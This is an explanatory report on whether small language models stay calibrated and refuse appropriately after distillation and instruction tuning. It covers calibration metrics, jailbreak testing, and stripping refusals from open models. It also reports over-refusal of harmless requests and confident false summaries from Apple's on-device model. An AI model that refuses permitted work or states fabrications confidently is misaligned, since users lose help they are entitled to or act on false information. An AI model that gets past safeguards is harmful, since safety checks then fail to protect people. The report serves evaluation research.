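# Fluency and caution in small language models: do distillation and instruction tuning leave calibration and refusal behind?

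## Small models, how they are trained, and how caution is measured

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It generates an answer by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Its behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. A small language model has up to about 8 billion, while the largest models whose size is public have more than a trillion.

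Small models have become very fluent: they produce well-formed, assured, on-topic text, whether or not it is correct. Many of them learned from text that larger models generated, and nearly all are further trained to follow instructions, so a reply from a model on a phone can have the tone and layout of a reply from a model a hundred times its size. The small model may not be as cautious, where caution means confidence that matches accuracy, readiness to answer "I don't know", and sound judgment about which requests to turn down. Researchers disagree about how cautious small models are, partly because the effects of a model's size, its training, and the test are easy to confuse.

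### What counts as small

Researchers have no agreed size cutoff for small language models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a typical range of about 100 million to 5 billion parameters, but sets its own upper limit at 7 billion because most model families include a version of that size. The same reasoning supports a limit of 8 billion, since some of the families that researchers test most often, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, include a version of that size.

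Several companies released new small models in 2026. In June, Apple announced AFM 3 Core, a 3-billion-parameter model that runs on its devices. Google's Gemma 4 family includes two small models, E2B and E4B. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes a version of E2B for the chip in Pixel phones that plans trips and suggests recipes without an internet connection. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-2B*, a 2-billion-parameter model from a Chinese laboratory, has an on-device tag on its download page. Liquid AI released the smallest of the group, LFM3-1.7B, in October. The company's announcement, *Introducing LFM3* (2026), lists phones, laptops and a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) among the hardware on which it tuned the design.

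Memory usually determines where a model can run. At the standard precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 2.3 billion parameters in working memory needs about 4.6 gigabytes. Developers reduce this by quantization, which rounds each parameter to a coarser value that can be stored in fewer bits. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) lists 4.6 gigabytes for E2B before quantization and 0.8 after, compared with 9.0 and 2.3 for E4B.

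Parameter counts have become harder to interpret, though. The "E" in E2B stands for "effective". The model has 5 billion parameters in total, but more than 2 billion of them are in lookup tables that add little computation. E4B has 4.5 billion effective parameters out of 8 billion, which puts it at the limit. Mixture-of-experts models hold many blocks of parameters but activate only a few of them for each token. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced keeps 20 billion parameters in a device's flash storage and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, noted that macOS 27 put it on every Mac that can run Apple Intelligence, where any script can call it. OpenBMB's newest model, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, has 15 billion parameters and activates 2.77 billion, according to a December 2026 article by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released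 on December 4, has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local deployment.

None of these models is small by total parameters, but all of them are small by the computation each token needs. Extreme quantization also complicates the definition of a small model, because it reduces the memory a model needs without removing parameters. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) presents a 27-billion-parameter model that the company compressed from 54 gigabytes to 3.9, at a little over one bit per parameter, so that it fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. Models that could run on a phone used to be the ones with few parameters, but that is no longer always true. Most of the research on caution concerns dense models, which use all their parameters for every token,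 and its findings may not apply to sparse ones.

People also use relatively small models through cheap hosted services. Inkling 2 Mini, a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, can run on a MacBook, but its developer, Thinking Machines, also hosts it for $0.15 per million input tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores higher at about a quarter of the cost per task. The leading laboratories do not publish parameter counts for their cheaper models, including GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Apple gives sizes for its two on-device models but not for its server models. A low price suggests a small model but could equally reflect a sparse design, better hardware or a subsidy. So nearly everything researchers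 know about size and caution comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and above all from families that come in several sizes.

### How developers train them

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, for one token is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave it, so the loss is about 0.1 if q was 0.9 and 2.3 if q was 0.1. Small models are now pretrained on a great deal of text. Liquid AI used 22 trillion tokens for LFM3, or roughly 13,000 for every parameter of the 1.7-billion-parameter version. The pretrained model continues documents and has learned facts, grammar and style, but it does not yet reliably treat its input as a request.

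In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on requests paired with good answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. They also introduce a chat template, special markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the model's reply ends. For instance, the Gemma Team's pretrained models finish on an end-of-text marker, while its instruction-tuned models finish on an end-of-turn marker. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* that the template affects how a model responds to harmful requests after further training.

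In the next stage, preference training, people or another language model compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, these comparisons train a reward model, which scores answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model drifts from where it started. For mathematics and code, developers often replace human judgment with an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Apple's recipe follows this general order, with pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning (which includes instruction tuning) combined with several stages of reinforcement learning. Much of a model's refusal behavior comes from instruction tuning and preference training,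 because developers add examples of requests to decline at those stages.

A small model can go through all of this on its own, or it can be derived from a larger model. Wang and colleagues list three methods for deriving one: quantization, pruning (deleting the parameters that matter least) and distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs or output probabilities of a "teacher".

#### Distillation

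In the simplest kind of distillation, the developer sends the teacher many requests, saves the text of its answers and trains the student on that text as though people had written it. This requires only the teacher's replies, so it works even when the teacher is a closed commercial model.

The other main kind of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the answer to a question is a year, and the teacher gives 60% to 1791 and 40% to 1792. If the developer saves only one answer from the teacher, such as "1791", the student's training data leaves out the 40% on 1792. Matching probabilities keeps the whole split, which researchers call a soft target; the single token is a hard target. Soft targets carry more information per example, but the developer needs access to the teacher's internal probabilities, and the method is simplest when the two models share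 a vocabulary of tokens.

Many developers mix the two signals. Budathoki and colleagues use a standard form of the combined loss:

L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · L_KD

L_CE is the same cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, −log q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the student's probability for the reference answer y to request x. L_KD is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, the average of log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) over answers drawn from the teacher's distribution p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The weight α ranges from 0 to 1. Budathoki and colleagues set it to 0.5 and took their reference answers from an existing instruction dataset. If a developer uses the teacher's answers instead, L_CE becomes distillation on text, and the formula combines it with distillation on the teacher's probabilities.

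If 1791 is the reference answer in the example of the two years, cross-entropy alone would push the student toward 100% on 1791, and the KL term alone would push it toward the teacher's 60%. With α at 0.5, the combined loss is lowest at 80%. Even if training worked perfectly, the student would end up more confident than its teacher, because half of the loss has a target of 100% on the reference answer.

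On-policy distillation is a newer variant that turns the procedure around. A student that trains only on its teacher's text never practices recovering from its own mistakes. In the on-policy version the student generates the answer, and the teacher scores it token by token. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, write the loss as a sum over the positions t in an answer y that the student generated:

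L_OPD = average of Σₜ KL( student(· | y₍<t₎, x) ‖ teacher(· | y₍<t₎, x, z) )

The term y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. The reverse KL divergence, from student to teacher, most heavily penalizes tokens to which the student assigns high probability and the teacher assigns low probability. The term z is extra information that only the teacher receives, such as a worked solution or feedback from a program that checks answers. In the methods Zhang and colleagues study, the teacher is the same model as the student, with z added to its input. In other setups, the teacher is a larger model and there may be no z.

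### Measuring confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways to compare it with the model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to end each answer with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85". Others use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, or sample many answers to the same question and measure how often they agree. These methods can give different results for the same model, so a finding about stated confidence may not hold for token probabilities.

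A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Three measures of calibration are common.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so zero is the best score. To calculate it, researchers group the answers into bins by confidence (90 to 100%, 80 to 90% and so on), find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

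The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. Unlike calibration error, it shows the direction of the mistake, with positive values for overconfidence. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model is 20 points overconfident on half the questions and 20 points underconfident on the other half, its gap is zero and its calibration error is 0.20.

The Brier score takes each answer's confidence as a number between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, squares the result, and averages over all answers. Zero is best here too, and a confident wrong answer raises the score far more than a hesitant one.

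If a model answers 100 questions with 95% confidence in each and gets 31 right, its overconfidence gap is 95 − 31 = 64 points. That accuracy is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues report 31.0% for Qwen3-8B on science questions, with a mean stated confidence of 0.897. Each of the 31 right answers adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the hypothetical model's Brier total and each of the 69 wrong ones adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the average is about 0.62.

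Now suppose the same model assigns 31% confidence to every answer. The gap and the calibration error are both zero, and the Brier score drops to about 0.21. The model is perfectly calibrated by the definition above, but its confidence is little help in deciding which answers to trust, because it is the same for the 31 correct answers and the 69 wrong ones.

The model lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model can have excellent discrimination but terrible calibration, as a third version of the example shows.

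| Confidence on the 100 answers | Overconfidence gap | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 64 points | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 31% on every answer | 0 points | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 95% on right answers, 90% on wrong ones | 61 points | 0.56 | 1.0 |

The model in the bottom row looks almost as bad as the one in the top row by both the gap and the Brier score. Yet a developer could separate all its right answers from its wrong ones with a threshold at 92%. This kind of miscalibration is fairly easy to repair after training by rescaling the numbers, but rescaling can't give a model discrimination it lacks. The signal needed to tell right answers from wrong ones can be hard to find. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026), classifiers that used the internal states of two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM2-1.7B, performed at or near chance on this task.

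Ties matter because many models give nearly the same high number to everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a stricter version of the AUC that gives no credit for ties. Both constant models above would score 0 on it.

Differences in accuracy also complicate calibration comparisons between models of different sizes. Suppose a small model and a large one both give 90% confidence to every answer, but the small one gets 31% right and the large one 80%. Their gaps between confidence and accuracy are 59 points and 10 points. The small model is more overconfident, but the whole difference comes from accuracy. The Brier score also depends on accuracy. For a model with constant confidence c and accuracy a, it equals (c − a)² + a(1 − a), and the second term is largest when a is 50%. A perfectly calibrated constant model therefore scores 0.25 at 50% accuracy, which is worse than the 0.21 it would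 score at 31%. A study of size and calibration needs to report accuracy, confidence and discrimination separately.

### Abstention and refusal

Abstention means declining to answer because the model doesn't know the answer or the question has none. Refusal means declining a request because carrying it out would do harm. The replies can look alike ("I'm sorry, I can't help with that"), and the literature often uses one word for both. The Gemma Team, for example, writes that it included training data to encourage "refusals to minimize hallucinations", which are abstentions in the terms used here. To abstain well, a model needs some signal of whether it knows the answer, whereas refusing well depends on recognizing what a request is for, even if the model knows the answer perfectly. A model that is good at one is therefore not guaranteed to be good at the other, and the same training may not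 improve both.

Whether a model should abstain depends on how confident it is and how the test is scored. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducts k points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is p − k(1 − p), so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above k/(1 + k). On an ordinary accuracy test k is zero, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. When k is 1, the threshold is 50%.

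On the 100 questions with k = 1, a model that answers everything scores 31 − 69 = −38. The model that gives every answer 31% confidence would always abstain and score 0, which is better but not useful. The model that gives right answers 95% and wrong ones 90% would also score −38 with the 50% threshold, because it would never abstain. With a 92% threshold, it would answer only the questions it gets right and score 31, the best possible result for its knowledge. Good abstention thus depends on both discrimination and a sensible threshold.

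This is also why a test of abstention should report how many questions a model tried to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) does so for a factual knowledge test. The new model's accuracy was 34%, against 32% for its predecessor, but the share of questions attempted fell from 77% to 53%, so the success rate among attempted questions rose from about 42% to about 64%.

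The most common measure of refusal is the unsafe answer rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Researchers also call it attack success rate, jailbreak success rate or violation rate. They send the model a set of harmful requests, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether each reply complies. Some studies send the requests plainly, while others wrap them in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's training. A jailbreak might, for example, put the request in code or a rare language, or add a string of characters that an algorithm has optimized against the model's internals. Wang and colleagues used 70 harmful questions in 14 categories of risk, and eight jailbreak methods.

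The measured rate of unsafe answers depends heavily on the benchmark. Before modifying Llama 3.2 3B, Budathoki and colleagues measured rates from 3% to 27% across four benchmarks. Sample size also matters. With 70 questions and a true rate of 40%, sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way. Unsafe answers from very weak models can also be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that some of the smallest models responded to harmful requests with repetitive text, which a judge may count as compliance even though it is useless.

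A bigger problem is that the unsafe answer rate doesn't measure whether a model also refuses harmless requests. A model that refuses every request has an unsafe answer rate of 0%, the best possible score, but it is useless. Its false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses, is 100%. Researchers usually measure false refusals on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Refusal judgment means refusing harmful requests while answering the harmless ones that look like them.

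A model that refused 70% of requests at random would have an unsafe answer rate of 30% and a false refusal rate of 70%. The two rates would add up to 100% at any other level of random refusal too, so only a sum below 100% is evidence that the model can tell unsafe requests from safe ones. If new training data cut a model's unsafe answer rate from 30% to 10% but raised its false refusal rate from 5% to 25%, the sum would stay at 35%, and the model might simply have become more reluctant to answer. A paper that reported only the unsafe answer rate would call this a large gain in safety.

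That trade could still be worth making if the harms are serious enough, but most ordinary requests are harmless. Among 10,000 requests of which 10 are harmful, the new data would prevent two more unsafe answers and, if the harmless requests were all of the kind in the test, add nearly 2,000 false refusals. The real number of false refusals would be lower because most everyday requests look nothing like harmful ones, but a test made up only of harmful requests can't measure it. Some evaluators have begun to score refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones together. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, for instance, measures how well a model balances the two and includes a test of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques.

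## Four views on why small models may lack caution

People who expect small models to be less cautious than large ones disagree about the cause. Some blame distillation, some a lack of capability, and some the priorities of the companies that train the models. Others accept that small models may be less cautious but doubt that this does much harm. Many researchers hold a mixture of these views, but the views are worth separating because they predict different results and call for different remedies.

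### Distillation passes on manner but not caution

A student model learns only from its training data. A developer who wants a good coding assistant asks the teacher model for code, so the student trains on thousands of expert replies but almost no examples of the teacher refusing a harmful request or saying "I don't know" to a question it can't answer.

Copying the teacher's style also affects how confident the student sounds. A teacher that gets 90% of the questions in some field right can reasonably answer without hedging. A student that copies this style but gets only 50% right sounds just as confident, though it is wrong five times as often.

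On this view, adding refusals to the data may not be enough, because a refusal contains the teacher's decision but not the reasons for it. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three open student models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini to protect them against jailbreaks in many languages, but the students became less safe. One explanation is that o1-mini's refusals came from a complex policy or chain of reasoning that a student can't recover from the answers alone. Harmless data can have a similar effect. Budathoki and colleagues distilled three students on ordinary instructions, and all three became less safe on most benchmarks.

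Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the best-known statement of this view. In February, the company accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", so dangerous capabilities would spread without them. OpenAI made a similar argument to Congress that month, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

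Anthropic says the laboratories mostly sought answers involving reasoning, tool use and coding. A model trained on those answers would see few refusals, which fits the proposed mechanism. But Anthropic published no safety tests of the resulting models alongside the accusation, and its statement said only that they were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, because it competes with these laboratories and used the case to argue for export controls on chips. In July, Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed the US government to act.

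The statement concerns rival laboratories' models, not small models as such. The three companies' flagship models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and it is unclear how much distillation contributed to them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had almost no effect, but that the other two laboratories may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. Helen Toner, who leads a research center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, testified that public information does not establish how large a role distillation plays in Chinese AI (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

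Both Anthropic and Toner point out that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash. Neither suggests that those models lack safeguards. A company that distills its own model can collect refusals as well as code and add safety training afterward. A competitor could also choose to add safety training. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo covered in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* that distillation campaigns let foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. If the removal is deliberate, the missing safeguards result from a developer's decision rather than from distillation itself.

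This view can still be tested. If it is right, a distilled model should be less cautious than a model of the same size and skill that learned without a teacher. The models must be matched on skill because distillation is meant to raise it. The gap in caution should be largest when the developer trained the distilled model only on the teacher's text and added no safety training.

### Caution follows capability

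Judging when to refuse a request takes understanding. A parent and a poisoner might both ask which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the rest of the conversation may be the only way to tell them apart. A model that can't follow a long or disguised request can't recognize the harm in it, and one that relies on alarming words will refuse harmless questions that contain them. Judging when to abstain also takes some skill. So a large model should be more cautious than a small one trained with the same data and methods.

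Weak models can also look more cautious than they are. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used an automated judge that labeled an answer non-harmful whenever it found no harmful assistance. The paper then audited 200 of these answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, a range that extends beyond small models as defined here. Only 40% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce anything usable. Among models of 27 to 31 billion parameters and closed commercial models, genuine refusals made up 70% to 91% in every language. The unsafe answer rate can therefore make small models look safer than they are, and any real benefit of size may be larger than it appears.

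Size may matter more for some kinds of judgment than for others. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) includes 27 models built for particular countries, with 1.3 to 671 billion parameters. The success rate of attacks showed no clear trend with size. Sensitivity to local culture rose with size (a correlation of 0.68) but averaged only 13.8% even among the largest models. This would make sense if understanding a situation takes more capability than refusing an obviously harmful request. But the models came from many developers with different training recipes, so the effects of size are hard to separate from those of training.

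*Unpredictable Safety* (2026), a comparison of five open models, has the same problem. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, was the safest, and the smallest, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo, was the least safe. The paper explicitly does not attribute this difference to size, because the models also differed in training data and methods.

Comparing models within a family removes some of that difficulty. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's Llama 3 family and concluded that refusal improves with scale. The one large exception was again Llama 3.3 70B, which complied with dangerous requests much more often than the other Llama models, smaller and larger. The two studies used different requests, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Even so, a model that is unusually unsafe for its family can be the safest in a group from several developers, which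 suggests that the developer matters at least as much as the size.

If understanding is the bottleneck, training a small model to reason about a request before answering should help. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EASE*, trained small models to reason only about suspected jailbreaks, since reasoning about every request would be slow on a phone. Their method cut jailbreak success by up to 17% compared with ordinary refusal training, and used up to 90% less extra computation than a method that reasons about every request. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied students that learn safety reasoning from stronger models. The students were still less safe than their teachers, but the gap was not proportional to size or capability, contrary to what the simplest version of this view would suggest.

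The main prediction is that, among models that share a training recipe, larger ones should give fewer unsafe answers and fewer false refusals, with the greatest improvement on borderline and disguised requests. Researchers disagree about whether this happens. According to the literature review in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), the HarmBench study found no link between size and robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, whereas research on small models suggests there is one.

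### Developers decide how cautious a model is

The third view attributes caution mainly to how much effort a developer puts into it. Models of similar size can differ greatly. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), Mistral 7B carried out 91% of 300 plainly worded harmful requests. The rate was 12% for Gemma 2 9B, 7.3% for Gemma 3 4B, and at most 3.3% for both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. With 300 requests, the 95% margin of error on each rate is less than four percentage points. Size can't explain the pattern, because Llama 3.2 3B has less than half as many parameters as Mistral 7B.

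Llama 3.2 3B is also a problem for the strongest form of the distillation view. According to the model's download page, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, Meta made the 1B and 3B versions by pruning, then used output probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets in pretraining. Meta then put them through several rounds of instruction tuning and preference training, with borderline and adversarial prompts in the safety data. The 3B model refused plain harmful requests about as often as the 8B model. So a model distilled early in training can still refuse reliably if safety training comes later. Distillation may do more damage as the last step, as in the experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, who distilled models that already had safety training.

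Developers' habits also seem to persist. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), refusal and compliance varied less within model families than between them, across generations and sizes. Alibaba's Qwen models rarely refused harmless prompts in any generation tested, while the Falcon and Jais families intervened often. A survey of 63 small models, also covered in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found large differences between families.

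In October 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* called the company's cheaper model its "safest model yet" by one measure, a lower rate of misaligned behavior than the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. This is weaker evidence than the results for open models because Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes, and its automated test covered misaligned behavior in general, so it doesn't directly measure refusal judgment.

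A loose version of this view is hard to refute, because almost any difference in caution could reflect some choice that a developer made. The view is more informative if it also claims that the same effort produces the same caution at every size. There is reason to doubt that claim, because Meta found that its smaller Llama 3 models needed a larger share of safety data than the bigger ones. Meta also warned users of Llama 3.2 that smaller models have "a different alignment profile" and a different tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. A developer may be able to make a small model cautious, but with more false refusals or a greater loss of skill than in a larger model.

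If developers' choices matter most, models of equal size from different companies should differ more in caution than models of different sizes from the same company. A distilled model from a careful developer should also be about as cautious as an undistilled one.

### How much harm an incautious small model can do

The fourth view is more about the consequences of missing caution than its causes. Small models have learned less that is dangerous, so they have less to reveal. If a model's instructions for a weapon would be wrong or useless, it matters much less whether the model refuses to write them.

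Dombrowski and colleagues provide the main evidence for this in a study from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They measured what they call the safety gap in Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. For each model, they multiplied the share of dangerous requests it complied with by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. The test questions were mostly harmless, so the models rarely refused to answer them. The researchers then removed the models' refusal training and measured both numbers again. The safety gap is the increase in the product.

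With their safeguards in place, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Without them, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while the models' knowledge hardly changed. The gap grew with size because the larger models knew more, so missing safeguards matter more in a large model than in a small one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family showed the same pattern.

Several companies have used similar reasoning when releasing models. Meta tested whether Llama 3.1 70B and 405B would help people plan chemical or biological attacks, and decided that the results also covered the 1B and 3B models because those were less capable. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under a less restrictive safety standard than Sonnet 4.5 because it posed only limited risks concerning weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* trained the gpt-oss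 models, which are larger than 8 billion parameters, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They still performed worse than o3, a closed model that was below OpenAI's "High" level for biological risk.

The FAR.AI result is less reassuring about small models than it first appears. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1B model to about 85% for the 405B one. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the smallest model already had about half of the largest model's advantage over chance. But recognizing a right answer is much easier than writing accurate instructions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones. Small models' performance probably drops more than large models' on these harder tasks.

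Small models also keep changing. Meta pretrained Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens in 2024, while Liquid AI pretrained its 1.7-billion-parameter LFM3 on 22 trillion in 2026. Some heavily compressed larger models now fit on phones too, so running on a phone is no longer a reliable sign that a model knows little.

#### Filters

A developer can also add a filter, usually a separate classifier that reads the user's request, the model's reply, or both, and blocks anything it labels harmful. The filter can itself be a small language model. For phones and other constrained devices, Meta recommends Llama Guard 3-1B or its mobile version. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a framework for keeping small models safe after release, cites LiteLMGuard, an on-device filter meant to counter weaknesses that quantization introduces.

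A filter can compensate for much of a model's missing caution, but perhaps not all of it. A filter that missed one unsafe reply in ten, regardless of the model, would cut Mistral 7B's unsafe answer rate from 91% to about 9%, which is still nearly three times the rate of Llama 3.2 3B with no filter. In practice the filter might miss more, because a disguised request that gets past a small model may also get past a small filter. It would also block some harmless requests, adding to the false refusal rate.

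Memory is another constraint. On an Android phone, one quantized version of Llama 3.2 1B used about 1.9 gigabytes. Adding a filter of the same size could roughly double that.

#### Models without filters

Users can't switch off the filter on a model that a company runs on its own servers, but on a phone or laptop, whoever controls the software decides whether to have one. Meta writes that its models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation", but anyone who accepts the license can download Llama 3.2 1B and run it without a filter. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, made the same point about abusive images generated offline, where there are few opportunities for content moderation.

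People can also remove the refusals that a developer trained into an open model. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counts over 6,000 such altered models on the hosting site Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 open models they tried. These findings weaken the case for relying on a small model's refusals to stop determined misuse, however well its developer trained it, and make it more important that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

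But much misuse requires no dangerous knowledge. Over 293 days, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied thousands of servers running open models outside the controls of the major platforms. Vicens reported in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that they found hundreds of models without guardrails, and that the risks included spam, phishing and disinformation. The report gives no model sizes, but such schemes mostly require fluent text, which small models can produce with little computing power. Small models may still add only modest harm, because criminals can use larger open models instead.

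#### Confident mistakes

Filters for harmful content don't help when a model gives false information about a harmless subject. If the model sounds sure, people may act on it. A model can cause this problem without knowing anything dangerous, and knowing less makes the problem worse, so the knowledge argument works in the opposite direction.

Apple's notification summaries are the best-documented example. The feature shortens news alerts and messages on the user's device. In December 2024, it turned a BBC headline into a false report that Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect, had shot himself. Willison (2024), a software developer, also pointed to a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, which the feature shortened to "Netanyahu arrested". He believed the summaries came from Apple's own 3-billion-parameter model. Apple switched off news summaries in January 2025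 and brought them back later that year with iOS 26. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reports that people who tried the test version still found errors.

The nonprofit AI Forensics later tested the model more systematically in *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026). The model summarized 70,000 texts about people at work that contained an ambiguous pronoun. A cautious summary would have kept the ambiguity, but 77% of the summaries attached the pronoun to a particular profession, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In 900 other ambiguous social situations, the model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those inventions were stereotypical. In these cases, the model failed to abstain and supplied an answer that the text didn't contain. The rates don't establish that size was the cause, since a larger model with the same training might make similar choices.

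Each of these errors is minor compared with help in building a weapon, but there can be many of them. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that the feature is on hundreds of millions of devices. If 300 million devices each produced one summary a day and one in 10,000 was seriously wrong, there would be 30,000 such errors a day. Similar errors in medical or legal advice would do more damage, because people might base decisions on them.

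The fourth view is therefore strongest for rare, catastrophic misuse, where a small model's lack of knowledge provides real protection. It is weaker for fraud and spam, and it gives little reason to worry less about poor calibration.

### Where the views part

The first three views can all be partly right. A developer might distill a small model in a way that damages its caution, repair most of the damage with safety data, and still find that the model handles borderline requests worse than a larger one. It's also possible that one view better explains refusals and another calibration. Evidence for each view has to come from comparisons that change one factor at a time.

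| View | Prediction | Question that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation leaves caution behind | A distilled model is less cautious than an undistilled one of equal size and skill | Does learning from a teacher reduce caution when size and skill stay the same? |
| Caution follows capability | With one training recipe, larger models have fewer unsafe answers and fewer false refusals | Does size still matter when the recipe stays the same? |
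| Developers decide | Models of equal size differ widely, while one developer's models resemble each other | Do developers differ more than sizes do? |
| The shortfall does little harm | Small models give little dangerous help even without refusals, and filters stop most of the rest | Does most of the harm come from dangerous knowledge or from fluent, confident text? |

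## Whether distillation passes on confidence without the knowledge behind it

The idea that a student model copies its teacher's tone but not its knowledge dates from 2023, when many developers were training open models on answers from ChatGPT. Some of these models seemed almost as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether they were by training their own. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

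About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 requests, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the training lowered the models' scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. LLaMA 13B fell from 20 to 15 and the 7B version from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. Yet GPT-4, acting as judge, found an authoritative tone in 99% of answers after 20 million tokens of training, up from 57% for the original LLaMA and about the same as ChatGPT's 98%. One imitation answer, about two machine learning algorithms, followed the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but its content was completely wrong.

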